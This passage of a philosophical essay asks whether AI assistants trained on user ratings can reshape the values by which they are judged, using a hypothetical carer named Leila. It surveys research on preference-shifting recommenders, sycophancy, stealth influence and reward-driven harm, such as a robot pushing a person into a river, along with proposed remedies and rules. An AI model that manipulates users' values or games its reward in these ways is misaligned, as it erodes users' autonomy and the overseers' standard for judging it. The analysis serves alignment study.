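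Kudina, in *The technological mediation of morality*, uses the term "value dynamism" for a related effect, in which technologies help shape the meaning of the values that people then use to evaluate those technologies. She and Verbeek studied online comments about Google Glass, spectacles with a camera, and found people working out what privacy meant to them as they argued about the device. New concepts can contribute too. One example in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025) is "brain death", whose moral implications became clear only alongside new medical technology. Once ventilators could keep a body breathing after the brain had stopped working, doctors needed to decide whether the patient was dead.

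If this is right, nobody can judge technology from outside all technology. But people can still judge one technology by values that it has hardly affected, just as a cook can check one thermometer against another. And although an ultrasound scanner changes what parents decide, no manufacturer adjusts next year's scanner to produce more decisions of one kind.

### What an assistant adds

Scale is the most obvious difference between AI and earlier influences, but it makes an influence more important without making it a different kind. A speech published by the Institute for Ethics in AI (2026) at Oxford cites an estimate that social media recommender systems steer about 14 billion hours of attention a day, or roughly 1.7 hours for every person alive. Daily Nous' *Influential Ideas in an AI Era* predicts that popular AI systems will talk to more people than any individual ever could. But scripture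 and television have also reached billions of people.

A common source matters for a more specific reason. When many people judge the same thing, their separate errors tend to cancel out, but errors they share do not. If the errors of any two of n people have a correlation of ρ, their average judgement is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

people who make their errors independently. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred people are worth about nine, and a million are worth about ten. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, fears that people who rely on AI agents will have their choices framed from outside, and he proposes replacing "centralized digital rhetoric" with decentralised truth-seeking. A single national curriculum can also give a whole country the same errors, however, so this difference is one of degree.

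Advertisers have tested slogans for a century, so optimisation isn't new either. The purpose of the influence matters more. Most parents who shape a child's values want the child to have a good life, whereas a company may train a system to increase ratings or time spent on its app.

An AI system can also learn from people's responses. An AI assistant can adapt to each user while reaching millions, whereas a good salesman adapts to one customer at a time and a television station learns little about each of its millions of viewers. In a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), a recommender system learned to show users polarising political content early, because they were then more likely to accept its later recommendations.

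This combination gives the best answer to the objection. When a company trains a system on the responses of people the system has influenced, and then measures its success by those responses, the system can change the standard the company judges it by. The answer doesn't apply to everything called AI. A spelling checker that never learns from its users may change how they write, but it can't change the standard its makers judge it by.

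### Leila's new opinion

Suppose that in January a woman, Leila, believes a daughter should look after an ageing parent herself. Most evenings she talks to an AI assistant about her mother, who can no longer live alone. The assistant is sympathetic, asks what Leila wants for herself, and remarks that exhausted people make poor carers. By June she believes she owes her mother affection and good care but need not give up her career, and she is choosing a care home. She already knew the facts about her mother's health and the local homes in January, so the main change is in her values. She is happy with her new opinion. The company that made the assistant had trained it to earn high ratings from users and had no view about what daughters owe their mothers.

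Whether the assistant has changed what Leila ought to do depends partly on what morality is. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Dale and Saad call such claims "stance-independent". If moral realists are right, the assistant cannot change what daughters owe their mothers by changing what people think about it. The right aim for an AI system then has normative independence, although AI influence can still make people worse at finding out what that aim is.

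Constructivists believe instead that the moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would produce from people's moral attitudes. An assistant that changes those attitudes might then change the facts too. Dale and Saad observe that etiquette works this way. If enough people come to think that eating with their fingers is polite, then it is.

Under constructivism, Leila's current beliefs can still be mistaken. In Dale and Saad's example, a person thinks that wasting food is always wrong, but would drop this belief after reflecting with full information. If the right procedure involves such reflection, that person is mistaken by the standard of their own attitudes. Leila's new opinion could be mistaken in the same way, and the assistant would have changed the target only if it had changed what she would conclude after such reflection.

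The choice between these theories matters less than it seems to for someone building an AI system. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that developers have to align a system with beliefs about value, not with value itself, because even if realism is true, they can't give a computer direct access to the moral facts. Gabriel distinguishes six possible goals for alignment, and the kind of influence that changed Leila would affect them in different ways.

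| Goal of alignment | Could the assistant change it by persuading Leila? |
|---|---|
| Her instructions | Yes, as soon as she asks for help finding a care home |
| Her expressed intentions | Yes, because she now means what she asks for |
| Her revealed preferences | Yes, once her behaviour changes |
| The preferences she would have if rational and informed | Only if the change would survive better information and reasoning |
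| Her interests or well-being | Only by changing what is good for her, for example by making life at home miserable |
| The values of Leila or her society | Yes if the values are hers, but only by persuading many others if they are society's |

Gabriel argues that developers can't discover what an AI system ought to do just by studying what people believe, because people can be mistaken. He thinks using their beliefs could still be best, even if there are no moral facts, because shared values help communities cooperate. He proposes looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs would endorse on reflection. Such principles are a better target for developers than last month's ratings, but an assistant used by all of those people could influence what they endorse.

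The theories do differ about what could go wrong. A realist can say that AI has led an entire society into error, while someone who identifies right and wrong with society's current attitudes can say only that those attitudes have changed.

### The pill and the baobab tree

Would Leila have a reason to give up her new opinion if she learned how she came by it? Dale and Saad discuss a case inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you have lost your justification for it, because the pill would have worked just as well if the belief were false.

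Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to values. Sharon Street (2006) argued that natural selection had strongly influenced what people value, and that knowing stance-independent moral truths would not have helped our ancestors to reproduce. Our values would then match those truths only by a remarkable coincidence. Street concluded that moral facts depend on our attitudes, and defended a form of constructivism.

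A similar argument about Leila's assistant needs much less speculation about the distant past. Leila's conversion is evidence for the assistant's view only if the assistant would have been less persuasive had it been wrong. Suppose it would convince 60 of every 100 people like her whether its view was correct or mistaken. Her conversion would then be no evidence for the view. If it would convince 60 when correct but only 30 when mistaken, her conversion would double the odds that the view is correct. Since Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, it would be unwise to assume that the ratio between these two rates is high.

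This gives Leila a reason to be less confident in her June opinion, but not to return to her January one. She got the January opinion from her family, who may also have persuaded her whether or not they were right. An argument that debunks every value with a cause would leave her with no values. Dale and Saad report that some philosophers reject evolutionary debunking for this kind of reason, and they consider arguments against particular values more plausible than arguments against all of them. If Leila doubts only one opinion, she can still test it against her other values, such as her love for her mother and her dislike of unfairness between sons and daughters.

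### Sour grapes and the duties of daughters

Other philosophers ask whether a preference can lose its authority because of how it developed, even when no moral truth is at stake. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour to illustrate what he called adaptive preferences. He objected that these preferences form without the person noticing or controlling the process, and he distinguished this from a deliberate effort to want less.

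The economist Amartya Sen was more concerned about injustice. Gabriel quotes his remark that people who have had few opportunities and little hope may find it easier to accept deprivation. An AI system that gave them what they asked for would treat their low expectations as their true wishes. Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes malnourished women in a dry part of southern India who had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to see it differently. Nussbaum judges such preferences against a list of things that everyone should be able to do and be, including living in good health.

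The government programme influenced the women from outside, and Nussbaum thought it had done them good. Her account therefore does not support the idea that people's earlier, less influenced values are always better. The philosopher Enoch argues that adapting to circumstances makes a preference less autonomous only if injustice caused it. He also suggests that people may form adaptive preferences for the wrong kind of reason. For instance, the fact that grapes are out of reach is no reason to think they taste bad.

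These accounts may count against Leila's opinion in January. If she grew up in a family where sons had careers and daughters nursed their parents, her sense of duty may have been an adaptation to having no alternative. The assistant might then have helped her much as the government programme helped the women in India. But if the council had just cancelled the home help her mother needed, and the assistant made Leila comfortable with the only option left, her opinion in June would be the adaptive one.

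### Who reflects, and on what

Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), puts more weight on how people reflect. He describes autonomy as the capacity to think critically about one's desires and values, and to accept or try to change them. This reflection needs what he calls procedural independence, which means that other people have not undermined it by, for example, hypnosis or manipulation. Dworkin recognises that some influences improve people's critical faculties, and he doesn't require people to reflect alone.

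Leila has reflected on her new opinion and accepts it, so what matters is how the assistant affected that reflection. It probably improved her thinking if it gave her the best case for keeping her mother at home as well as the case against. If it praised her for "setting boundaries" whenever she complained, and changed the subject when she felt guilty, it probably undermined her thinking.

Leila's happiness with the result doesn't show which of these happened. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems that behave like people, warns of "stealth influence", in which a system pressures users under the guise of care or expertise, so they don't guard against it. It adds that someone who has gradually handed over her judgement to a system may be entirely satisfied. Someone an assistant has helped to think well may be equally satisfied, so a company can't tell the two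 apart by asking whether users are content.

An account based on what people now endorse also has difficulty with earlier influence. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, call such accounts "static" and object that they assume people formed their present values authentically. John Christman's 1991 historical account of autonomy avoids this assumption. He holds that a desire is autonomous only if the person did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to that process. Her judgement must also be free of self-deception and of anything that prevents self-reflection.

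To apply this test, Leila could reread her conversations and find out how the company trained the assistant. She might think she would have reached the same opinion by talking to a friend. Or she might notice that the assistant agreed with whatever she had just said, and feel that it had used her loneliness to get good ratings.

The test has two weaknesses. First, somebody has to choose which parts of a six-month history to show her, and if she asks the assistant for a summary, it could influence her again. Second, she might object to the process and still have good reason to keep the result. For example, a man who quit smoking because of a misleading poster can resent the poster and still have good reason not to start again.

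### January's Leila and June's

Perhaps neither the earlier nor the later Leila has the right to speak for both. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who intends to give the land he will inherit to the peasants. He fears that age will make him selfish, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can cancel. He makes her promise never to cancel it, even if he later begs her to. When he does beg her, she may feel that she still owes it to the young man to keep her promise.

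If Leila had asked the assistant in January to stop her from changing her mind, it would have had some reason to respect that wish later. But she hadn't considered that she might change, whereas the nobleman had thought about what he might become and judged it a corruption of his ideals. It is therefore less clear that her January self has a claim like his to have her earlier values respected.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) argues that some experiences change people in ways they can't properly imagine beforehand. Her main example is having a child. In January, Leila may not have been able to imagine how it would feel to put her own life first without guilt, so she could not have given fully informed consent to the change. A woman who decides to become a mother can't give it either, yet few people conclude that her new love for her child has no authority. So a change in values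 is not a fault just because it is large and unforeseeable.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew suggests that a person who expects her values to change should give some weight to what each of her selves wants. Suppose Leila would score the two options as follows.

| | Leila in January | Leila in June | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother stays with her | +6 | −4 | +1 |
| Mother goes to a care home | −6 | +5 | −0.5 |

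With equal weights, her mother should stay. The care home is the better choice only if January's Leila gets less than three-sevenths of the weight. Pettigrew's method also requires both selves to use the same scale, which is hard to check.

A greater problem with AI influence is that the assistant can change the scores. If it made June's Leila more enthusiastic, so that she gave the care home +9 instead of +5, its average would rise to +1.5 and the decision would change. The real-time reward in Carroll and colleagues' conspiracy example had the same weakness. One could give less weight to selves that resulted from manipulation, but the weighted sum doesn't identify them, so one would also need an account like Dworkin's or Christman's.

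### What Leila would want if she knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early alignment researcher, tried to find a better target for AI than people's present wishes. In his example, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wanted to help him would give him box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI system should similarly act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It should act where these extrapolated wishes agree.

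Such a procedure could remove some AI influence. If an assistant had misled Leila about how care homes treat their residents, a better-informed Leila would correct the mistake. But her case is harder, because she already knew the facts. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that someone with full information and skill at choosing means could still have any goal, including a harmful one. If Hume is right, idealised versions of Leila could still disagree about what daughters owe their mothers.

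Write E(θ) for what a person in cognitive state θ would want after the idealising procedure. The procedure protects its result from the assistant's influence if

E(θ_January) = E(θ_June).

If this equation holds, the assistant changed Leila's opinion but not what she would want after enough reflection, so the idealised target is independent of the assistant. If it doesn't hold, the assistant has changed that target too. Nobody knows for which values the equation holds. One reason for optimism is that an idealised Leila would know how the company had trained her assistant and could take this into account. Dale and Saad point out that debunking arguments can affect which preferences count as rational and which extrapolations count as coherent.

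Yudkowsky required agreement to prevent a few people from imposing their wishes on everyone else. This provides less protection than it seems to, because a shared influence can produce agreement. If a million people in Leila's position used similar assistants and the procedure didn't remove the assistants' influence, their extrapolated wishes would agree partly because of the assistants.

No human could carry out this idealisation and work out what billions of people would want under such conditions, so Yudkowsky gave the job to an AI system. Gabriel mentions a related idea, in which humanity spends a long period reflecting on morality, perhaps with help from advanced AI. In either case, an AI system might decide which facts people would learn, which arguments they would hear first, and when they had thought long enough.

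Even much smaller exercises have run into this difficulty. *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026) reports a study of designers who used generative AI to think about the values that new AI products should promote. The designers often struggled to tell where particular values had come from. One wanted to design a system that valued human creativity, then realised they were relying on ChatGPT's assumptions about what creativity is. The researchers think inexperienced designers may find it almost impossible to avoid settling for the AI's suggestions without outside help. Idealised people would be much better informed than these designers, but the study shows how easily a tool for examining values can also supply those values.

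Idealisation is therefore unlikely to be free of AI influence, though it may not need to be. An AI system that points out a contradiction in Leila's thinking influences her, but she can check the contradiction for herself. A better sign of trouble would be if her conclusions depended on which system helped her or which argument came first. Agreement between several systems would be reassuring only if the systems hadn't all learned from the same text or the same users.

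### A dispute about inauthentic values

Buijsman and colleagues argue that AI can give people inauthentic values, meaning values that conflict with their most central commitments. They concede that philosophers disagree about what makes a change in values authentic, but suggest that the person must at least be able, in principle, to become aware of the change, because otherwise she can't judge whether it suits who she is.

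Buijsman and colleagues present evidence that people often don't notice AI influence. In a 2023 experiment by Vicente and Matute, people who had classified medical images with help from a biased AI system kept making more errors after the help ended. In Jakesch and colleagues' study of writing assistants, only 10% of participants noticed the assistant's bias when it matched their own opinion, and only 30% when it didn't. Buijsman and colleagues infer from such results that small changes could build up over years. They consider this harder to repair than a loss of skill, because a person whose values have changed may not want the old ones back.

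In *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026) report and answer two objections that Aboodi (2025) made in a commentary. The first is that inauthentic value changes may be a problem if they result from manipulation, but are not a separate problem. The second is that only WEIRD cultures (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) care about authenticity and autonomy in this way. Buijsman and colleagues reply that alienation from one's identity is a problem designers should take into account, whether or not anyone has manipulated the user.

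Leila's case gives this reply some support, because nobody at the company wanted to change her opinion about daughters. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts of manipulation require a manipulative intention or attitude, which is often missing when algorithms select what people see. If there was anything wrong with how Leila changed, these accounts might not capture it. Aboodi's objection would be stronger with a broader definition of manipulation. Buijsman and colleagues themselves mention an account on which someone who influences others carelessly can also be a manipulator, and a company that trains an assistant on ratings without checking its effects on users might well be careless.

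But the condition about awareness doesn't separate good changes from bad ones very well. Leila could in principle notice the change by rereading her conversations, as could almost anyone who keeps a diary. If the condition required her to have noticed it, it would rule out much of what people value, since most of us picked up manners and loyalties from our families without noticing. So unawareness alone doesn't make a value inauthentic. It matters more as a problem of evidence, because someone who doesn't know where an opinion came from can't allow for the bias of its source.

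Aboodi's second objection is awkward for Buijsman and colleagues because they are especially worried about users outside the West. Language models tend to reflect American values, and users elsewhere may absorb them. If Leila's community cares more about duty to parents than about being true to oneself, defending her authenticity may impose one more Western value on her. But her community could object to the model's influence without using the concept of authenticity, by complaining that a foreign company's product was changing what families expect of one another without consulting them.

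### Alignment in reverse

A system can also come to fit people's values better without persuading them of anything. People may simplify their values until machines can satisfy them, instead of making machines respond to the full range of human values. *The message hidden within the pattern*, a paper published in *AI and Society* in 2026, calls this the reverse alignment problem. The paper builds on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which someone with rich values adopts a simplified measure in their place. For example, a woman might buy a step counter to become healthier and end up caring mainly about the number of steps.

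Suppose Leila had kept her mother at home and used an app to organise her care. She cares equally about five things: that her mother takes her medicine, eats well, sleeps well, feels loved and still has a say in the household. The app can track only the first three. If it helps Leila achieve those three perfectly, it satisfies 60% of what she cares about. If she gradually stops caring about the other two, it satisfies 100%, although the app is no better than before and her mother may be lonelier.

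*The message hidden within the pattern* argues that this simplification is already happening. That is plausible for some measures, but schools and employers were reducing people's goals to numbers long before AI. Simple measures are also sometimes an improvement. A checklist may well stop Leila from forgetting a dose of medicine. How much AI adds to this simplification is an empirical question, but experiments on persuasion can't answer it because they mostly measure whether people change their minds about one issue, not whether they care about fewer things.

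The case does show why Leila's satisfaction would be a poor standard for judging the app, even if she had simplified her values without pressure or deception. Feeling loved and having a say in the household are still good for her mother after Leila has stopped thinking about them. An evaluator who asked only Leila would give the app a perfect rating, and would need to ask her mother to find out what was missing.

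## What the programmes could aim at once influence is admitted

Leila's mother could correct the app's perfect rating because the app had not changed what she wanted. Researchers who accept that AI influences people can look for more people like her who can check a system, or they can stop trying to match people's current judgements. They could protect a baseline, limit how much a system changes people, govern how values form, hold systems to the norms of a role, or keep several sources of judgement independent of one another, though each of these goals keeps one kind of independence and gives up another.

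### Keeping some people out of reach

A protected baseline shows how far the judgements of a system's users have moved from those of similar people who don't use it. A lender can create one by having a panel judge a sample of files before the scores arrive. A chatbot company can switch off a feature for randomly chosen users, and a polling organisation can keep dated records of what people thought before a system existed. These judgements remain evidentially independent of the system, and comparing them with users' judgements shows how far the users' judgements have lost their causal independence from it.

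Detecting small effects requires large groups. If about half of people agree with a statement, a comparison between two groups of 1,000 has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, so it could easily miss a lasting change of two points. Groups of 10,000 reduce the margin to about 1.4 points. A popular chatbot has enough users for groups of that size, but no hospital has enough radiologists.

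The comparison also needs the right baseline. The neutral conversations in Teng and colleagues' study were also with a chatbot, and participants may already have used chatbots for years. At best, such a study shows what one persuasive conversation added, not what participants would have thought in a world without chatbots.

As use of an AI system spreads, the system starts to influence non-users through their contact with users. Suppose using an assistant raises a person's support for some policy by 6 points, and talking to users also raises everyone's support by 8 points times the share of people who use the assistant.

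| Share of people using the assistant | Change among users | Change among non-users | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 50% | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 13.2 | 7.2 | 6 |
| 100% | 14 | nobody left | unknown |

Comparing users with non-users gives a difference of 6 points in every row, although the full effect on users nearly doubles between the first row and the third. Comparing whole towns would capture more of the effect, because people mostly talk to those around them, but it requires some towns where hardly anyone uses the assistant. Without such towns, researchers can only compare one AI system with another, which helps a company choose between the two but can't reveal an influence they share.

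Even a perfect baseline is not necessarily worth restoring. Glickman and Sharot's participants judged moving dots more accurately after working with an accurate algorithm, so returning them to their baseline would have made their judgements worse. Where values have changed and there is no right answer, the baseline shows how much they changed but not whether anyone should reverse the change.

### A penalty for moving people

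A developer can also penalise influence during training. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to do this before real users see a new recommender. They train a model on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what people chose, then use it to simulate how preferences would develop under the new recommender. They score the items that simulated users choose by the users' preferences at that moment, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have had if a recommender had shown them items at random. They then train the new recommender to maximise the sum of the three scores.

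| Preferences used to score the items | Recommender trained on current preferences only | Recommender trained on all three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender in the middle column led its simulated users to enjoy items they would once have found worthless. Preventing this reduced engagement by about 30%.

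Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a recommender could gain by changing preferences, and they don't claim that every real platform works this way. Nobody can observe real users' preferences directly. When they estimated the scores with their learned model instead of using the true preferences, the penalised recommender still scored higher, but the unpenalised one's total rose from 6.33 to 8.91. A regulator could use such estimates to compare two recommenders, but the manipulative one would have passed a fixed mark of 8.

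Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations as a substitute for having no recommender. Ideally, they would use the preferences of someone who could survey all the available content and choose freely, but no such person exists. Random recommendations also influence people, and in the simulation they shifted users' preferences in roughly the opposite direction from the engagement-trained recommender. The method therefore protects causal independence only relative to random recommendations, and it penalises some harmless or welcome changes along with the bad ones.

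### An ice cream and a river

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the incentive to influence instead of penalising the influence. Designers first mark part of the world as "delicate", meaning easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. A user's political beliefs might qualify. The training objective then rewards an action only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part.

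In their illustration, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the robot can push them into the river. A robot trained in the ordinary way pushes them in. The path-specific objective calculates rewards as if the person were still on the path, so the robot gains nothing by pushing them and goes the long way round. If the person falls in by accident, the robot will take the short path.

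The same calculation works for a recommender. Suppose a woman is 60% likely to click on a gardening video, which leaves her tastes unchanged, and 50% likely to click on a conspiracy video, which makes her want more of them. She will click on 10 more videos this month if her tastes stay the same, and 14 if they change. Ordinary training favours the conspiracy video by 14.5 expected clicks to 10.6. The path-specific objective counts her later clicks as if her tastes had not changed, so it favours the gardening video by 10.6 to 10.5. But if she were 70% likely to click on the conspiracy video, this objective would favour it too, and her tastes would change just as much.

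Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that removing the incentive does not remove the influence. In their simulation of a content platform, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy. But simulated users came to like whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only where accidental influence rarely does harm. Farquhar and colleagues think this may be true of political beliefs, because people already face pressure from many directions, but warn that the content a user finds most interesting could also be what radicalises them.

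The calculation also requires information that no experiment can supply beyond a single step. A developer would have to know what the woman would click on after watching the conspiracy video if she still had the tastes of someone who had not watched it. Developers can estimate this from a simulation or from assumptions about how people work, but the objective is then only as good as that simulation or those assumptions.

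### Tutors and therapists

Limits on influence are awkward for anyone whose job is to change people. A maths tutor improves a pupil's exam results by changing what the pupil knows. If designers mark that knowledge as delicate, the tutor gets no credit for teaching under the path-specific objective. They could mark only the pupil's values, but a teacher who gets a boy to enjoy novels changes what he values by changing what he notices, and it is hard to see how a designer would separate the two changes.

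Kanwal and Tran set a budget for influence, which limits how far a system may depart from a baseline in total and at each step. The baseline depends on the setting, and in education it could be a human tutor. An AI tutor would then use none of its budget if it changed a pupil exactly as a human tutor would have.

The same idea could apply to therapy. Suppose a patient's fear of flying, on a scale of 0 to 10, would stay at 9 without treatment, fall to 4 with a human therapist and fall to 3 with an AI therapist. The AI system's influence is 6 points compared with no treatment, but only 1 point compared with the human therapist. Using the human therapist as the baseline would allow the AI system to provide ordinary treatment, but an influence budget of half a point would still rule out its extra 1-point improvement.

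Somebody also has to choose which human serves as the baseline. If that human is a tutor who discourages girls from studying physics, an AI tutor that encourages them will exceed its influence budget. Kanwal and Tran similarly concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence.

Their formula can also miss influence because it compares expected preferences. If a system were equally likely to push a user two points to the left or two points to the right, her expected position would not change, and the measured influence would be zero.

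### Two ways to love jazz

A budget treats a good argument and a trick alike if they change someone's preferences by the same amount, so some researchers would regulate how the change happens. The budget is one of five constraints in what Kanwal and Tran call constructive alignment. Under the other four, a system should not set a person's immediate wants against her deeper commitments, and she should endorse what happened, judging by the preferences she has afterwards. The system should not increase factual errors in the beliefs her preferences depend on. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

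Where one of these constraints fails, another may still apply. Bob would endorse his conversion afterwards, but the conspiracy theories would add factual errors to his beliefs, so the system would still violate a constraint. Leila's case is harder because she already knew the facts, she is happy with her new opinion, and it no longer conflicts with her career. Little except the influence budget restricts the assistant here, and Kanwal and Tran leave open the budget's size, the baseline and the measure of distance.

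*1. Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) starts from the claim that human values are malleable. The series it belongs to, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate change. An assistant that kept everyone's values fixed would therefore fail this standard too.

In the series, whether a change in someone's preferences is legitimate depends on how it happens. One person suspects he is missing something in jazz, goes to concerts and learns to love it. Another learns to love it in a cult that uses drugs and coercion. Both end up with the same taste, so an objection to the cult has to concern how the change happened. The proposed test is how far the person directs the process and can slow it, stop it or change its course, which is close to Dworkin's procedural independence. Someone whose video feed gradually fills with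 jazz falls between these two cases.

A company could measure part of this by asking a sample of users to steer their feeds away from a subject and counting how many succeed within a day. The test doesn't depend on whether the company approves of the subject, so it keeps some normative independence. But being able to steer a feed protects only people who want to do so, and someone who has come to love the feed may never try.

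*Who's in Charge?* (2026) applies a similar distinction to real conversations with chatbots. Its rubric for "value judgment distortion" excludes genuine moral learning, where a user thinks about the AI's perspective and feels that her new view represents her values. It also excludes cases where the AI helps her put into words what she already valued. To count, a distortion must come from the AI's influence within the interaction. This requirement stops raters from blaming a chatbot for the effects of a divorce or a new church, but it could also miss Leila, whose opinion changed over months of evening conversations, perhaps none of them decisive.

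### Anchor or horizon

An adviser that serves someone for years has to decide which changes in her values to follow. Lang (2025) calls this the anchoring problem in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*. The adviser can hold to the values she started with ("drop anchor") or follow whatever she values now ("chase the horizon"). Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for Bob and found faults with both approaches.

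Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, want AI systems to adapt as values evolve, for example by giving sustainability more weight as awareness of it grows. That is sensible if people have learned more about the climate. But if an AI system had produced the new attitude, it would be adapting to its own influence.

Lang imagines an adviser with one model of the user as he is and another of the person he hopes to become. The user, a lapsed vegetarian, asks whether to eat the meat his host has cooked. When the adviser reminds him of his ambition, he replies that he doesn't recognise himself in it. The adviser may have misunderstood him from the start, or the user may have changed his mind or be making an excuse.

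Lang proposes that the two of them reason about it together. Values the man has endorsed after deliberation get the benefit of the doubt, and a sudden, large and poorly explained change needs more justification than a small one with an obvious cause. The adviser can question a change and ask for reasons before it updates its models, but it can't force him to do anything.

This remedy works better against excuses than against AI influence. An adviser that shifted the man's values slightly each week might never trigger the higher burden of proof, and an adviser that had caused the change would be examining its own work. He could protect himself by writing down in January what he values and why, and asking a friend to compare this with what he says in June. The friend would at least give him evidence that did not come from the adviser.

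### The norms of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes dropping preferences as the target of alignment. It argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a single score cannot represent values a person is unable to trade off against one another. It is also unclear what alignment with someone's preferences would mean when those preferences change or conflict between situations. Adding up many people's preferences doesn't solve these problems, because the total may not reflect what is good for those people or what they could accept.

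They propose that each AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its social role. A system with a narrow task would follow the criteria for that task, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate these standards, which can differ between systems. An evaluator would check whether an AI tutor explained a subject accurately and fairly, not just whether the pupil enjoyed it.

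This gives a reason for the difference between Bob and Diana, which the numbers could not. Encouraging a tired client is part of a trainer's job, but turning readers into conspiracy theorists is not part of a news service's. It also allows for therapy, since therapists already have professional norms about which changes they may pursue and what consent they need.

The norms for a role do not depend on any single user's values. Leila's assistant can't change the standard for assistants by persuading Leila alone, but it could help to change it by persuading millions of people. People who have spent years with an agreeable assistant may come to think that a good assistant agrees with its user. Doctors had codes of conduct long before chatbots existed, but the role of AI companion has no comparable history, and the people who know that role best are also the people AI companions have influenced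 most.

The negotiation that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose could also be deliberately slow. If changing the norms required two votes a year apart, most of the effect of a single persuasive conversation would fade before the second vote, judging by Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up. The delay would do little to counter the influence of daily conversations, and it would also delay good changes.

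### Sources that fail separately

The remaining goal is to keep sources of judgement from sharing errors, which protects evidential independence. Suppose three reviewers are each wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in one case in 1,000. If they instead use the same assistant, and it misleads all three in 5% of cases, each reviewer can still be wrong 10% of the time overall, but all three are wrong in about one case in 20.

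An auditor can detect this by giving several sources the same cases and counting the mistakes they share. Values have no answer key, so the auditor can see only whether sources that used to disagree now agree, and they may have changed their views for good reasons.

Using several AI systems helps only if their judgements don't all come from the same source. Tzeng and Dignum recommend multi-agent systems for handling conflicts of value, such as a planning dispute among developers, residents and campaigners. If agents built on the same model represented all three groups, a compromise between them might reflect the model's tendencies. Courts, universities and newspapers can supply more varied judgements if they don't all consult the same AI assistant first.

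People also need a way to contest a judgement. A rejected applicant can ask for a reviewer who has not seen the AI's score, and the appeal may expose an influence that nobody had measured. This works because the applicant has a reason to complain, but someone whose own values have changed is usually content with the new ones and so has no reason to appeal.

### Article 5 and two companies' rules

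Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if they materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble allows for lawful psychological treatment and ordinary advertising.

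Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban can cover unintended manipulation, for instance if a system learned manipulative techniques from human feedback. The law can therefore apply to a system with an influence incentive, but only where serious harm follows. Leila made an informed decision that she is happy with, so Article 5 would probably not apply to her assistant.

The companies' own rules have no such threshold of harm. By 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, told them not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, including through selective emphasis or by concealing relevant facts. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says more about how users form beliefs. It asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and encourage independent thinking. One reason it gives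 is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them could have an outsized effect on society. It also says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

Both documents would fault an assistant that persuaded Leila by leaving out the case for keeping her mother at home. Neither clearly covers an assistant that argued fairly and still moved thousands of families in the same direction. Anthropic's text accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. That standard is reasonable for help with code, but weaker when the assistant has influenced the reflection.

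Regulators and courts can enforce Article 5, whereas each company writes and interprets its own document. Training can also produce behaviour that a written rule is meant to prevent. The Model Spec already contained a warning against sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update. None of the three texts contains an instruction for companies to measure how their users' values change over months, which would be the most direct way to find an influence that breaks no rule in any single conversation.

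### An audit, a training run and a vote

The five goals would lead to different changes in a fairness audit, a training run on human preferences, and a public vote in which people can consult an AI adviser.

| Goal | Fairness audit of a lender | Preference-training run | Public vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect a baseline | A panel judges a sample of files without seeing the scores | Some annotators have never used the model, and others record their opinion before reading its answer | Pollsters record opinions before the adviser opens, and some districts go without it |
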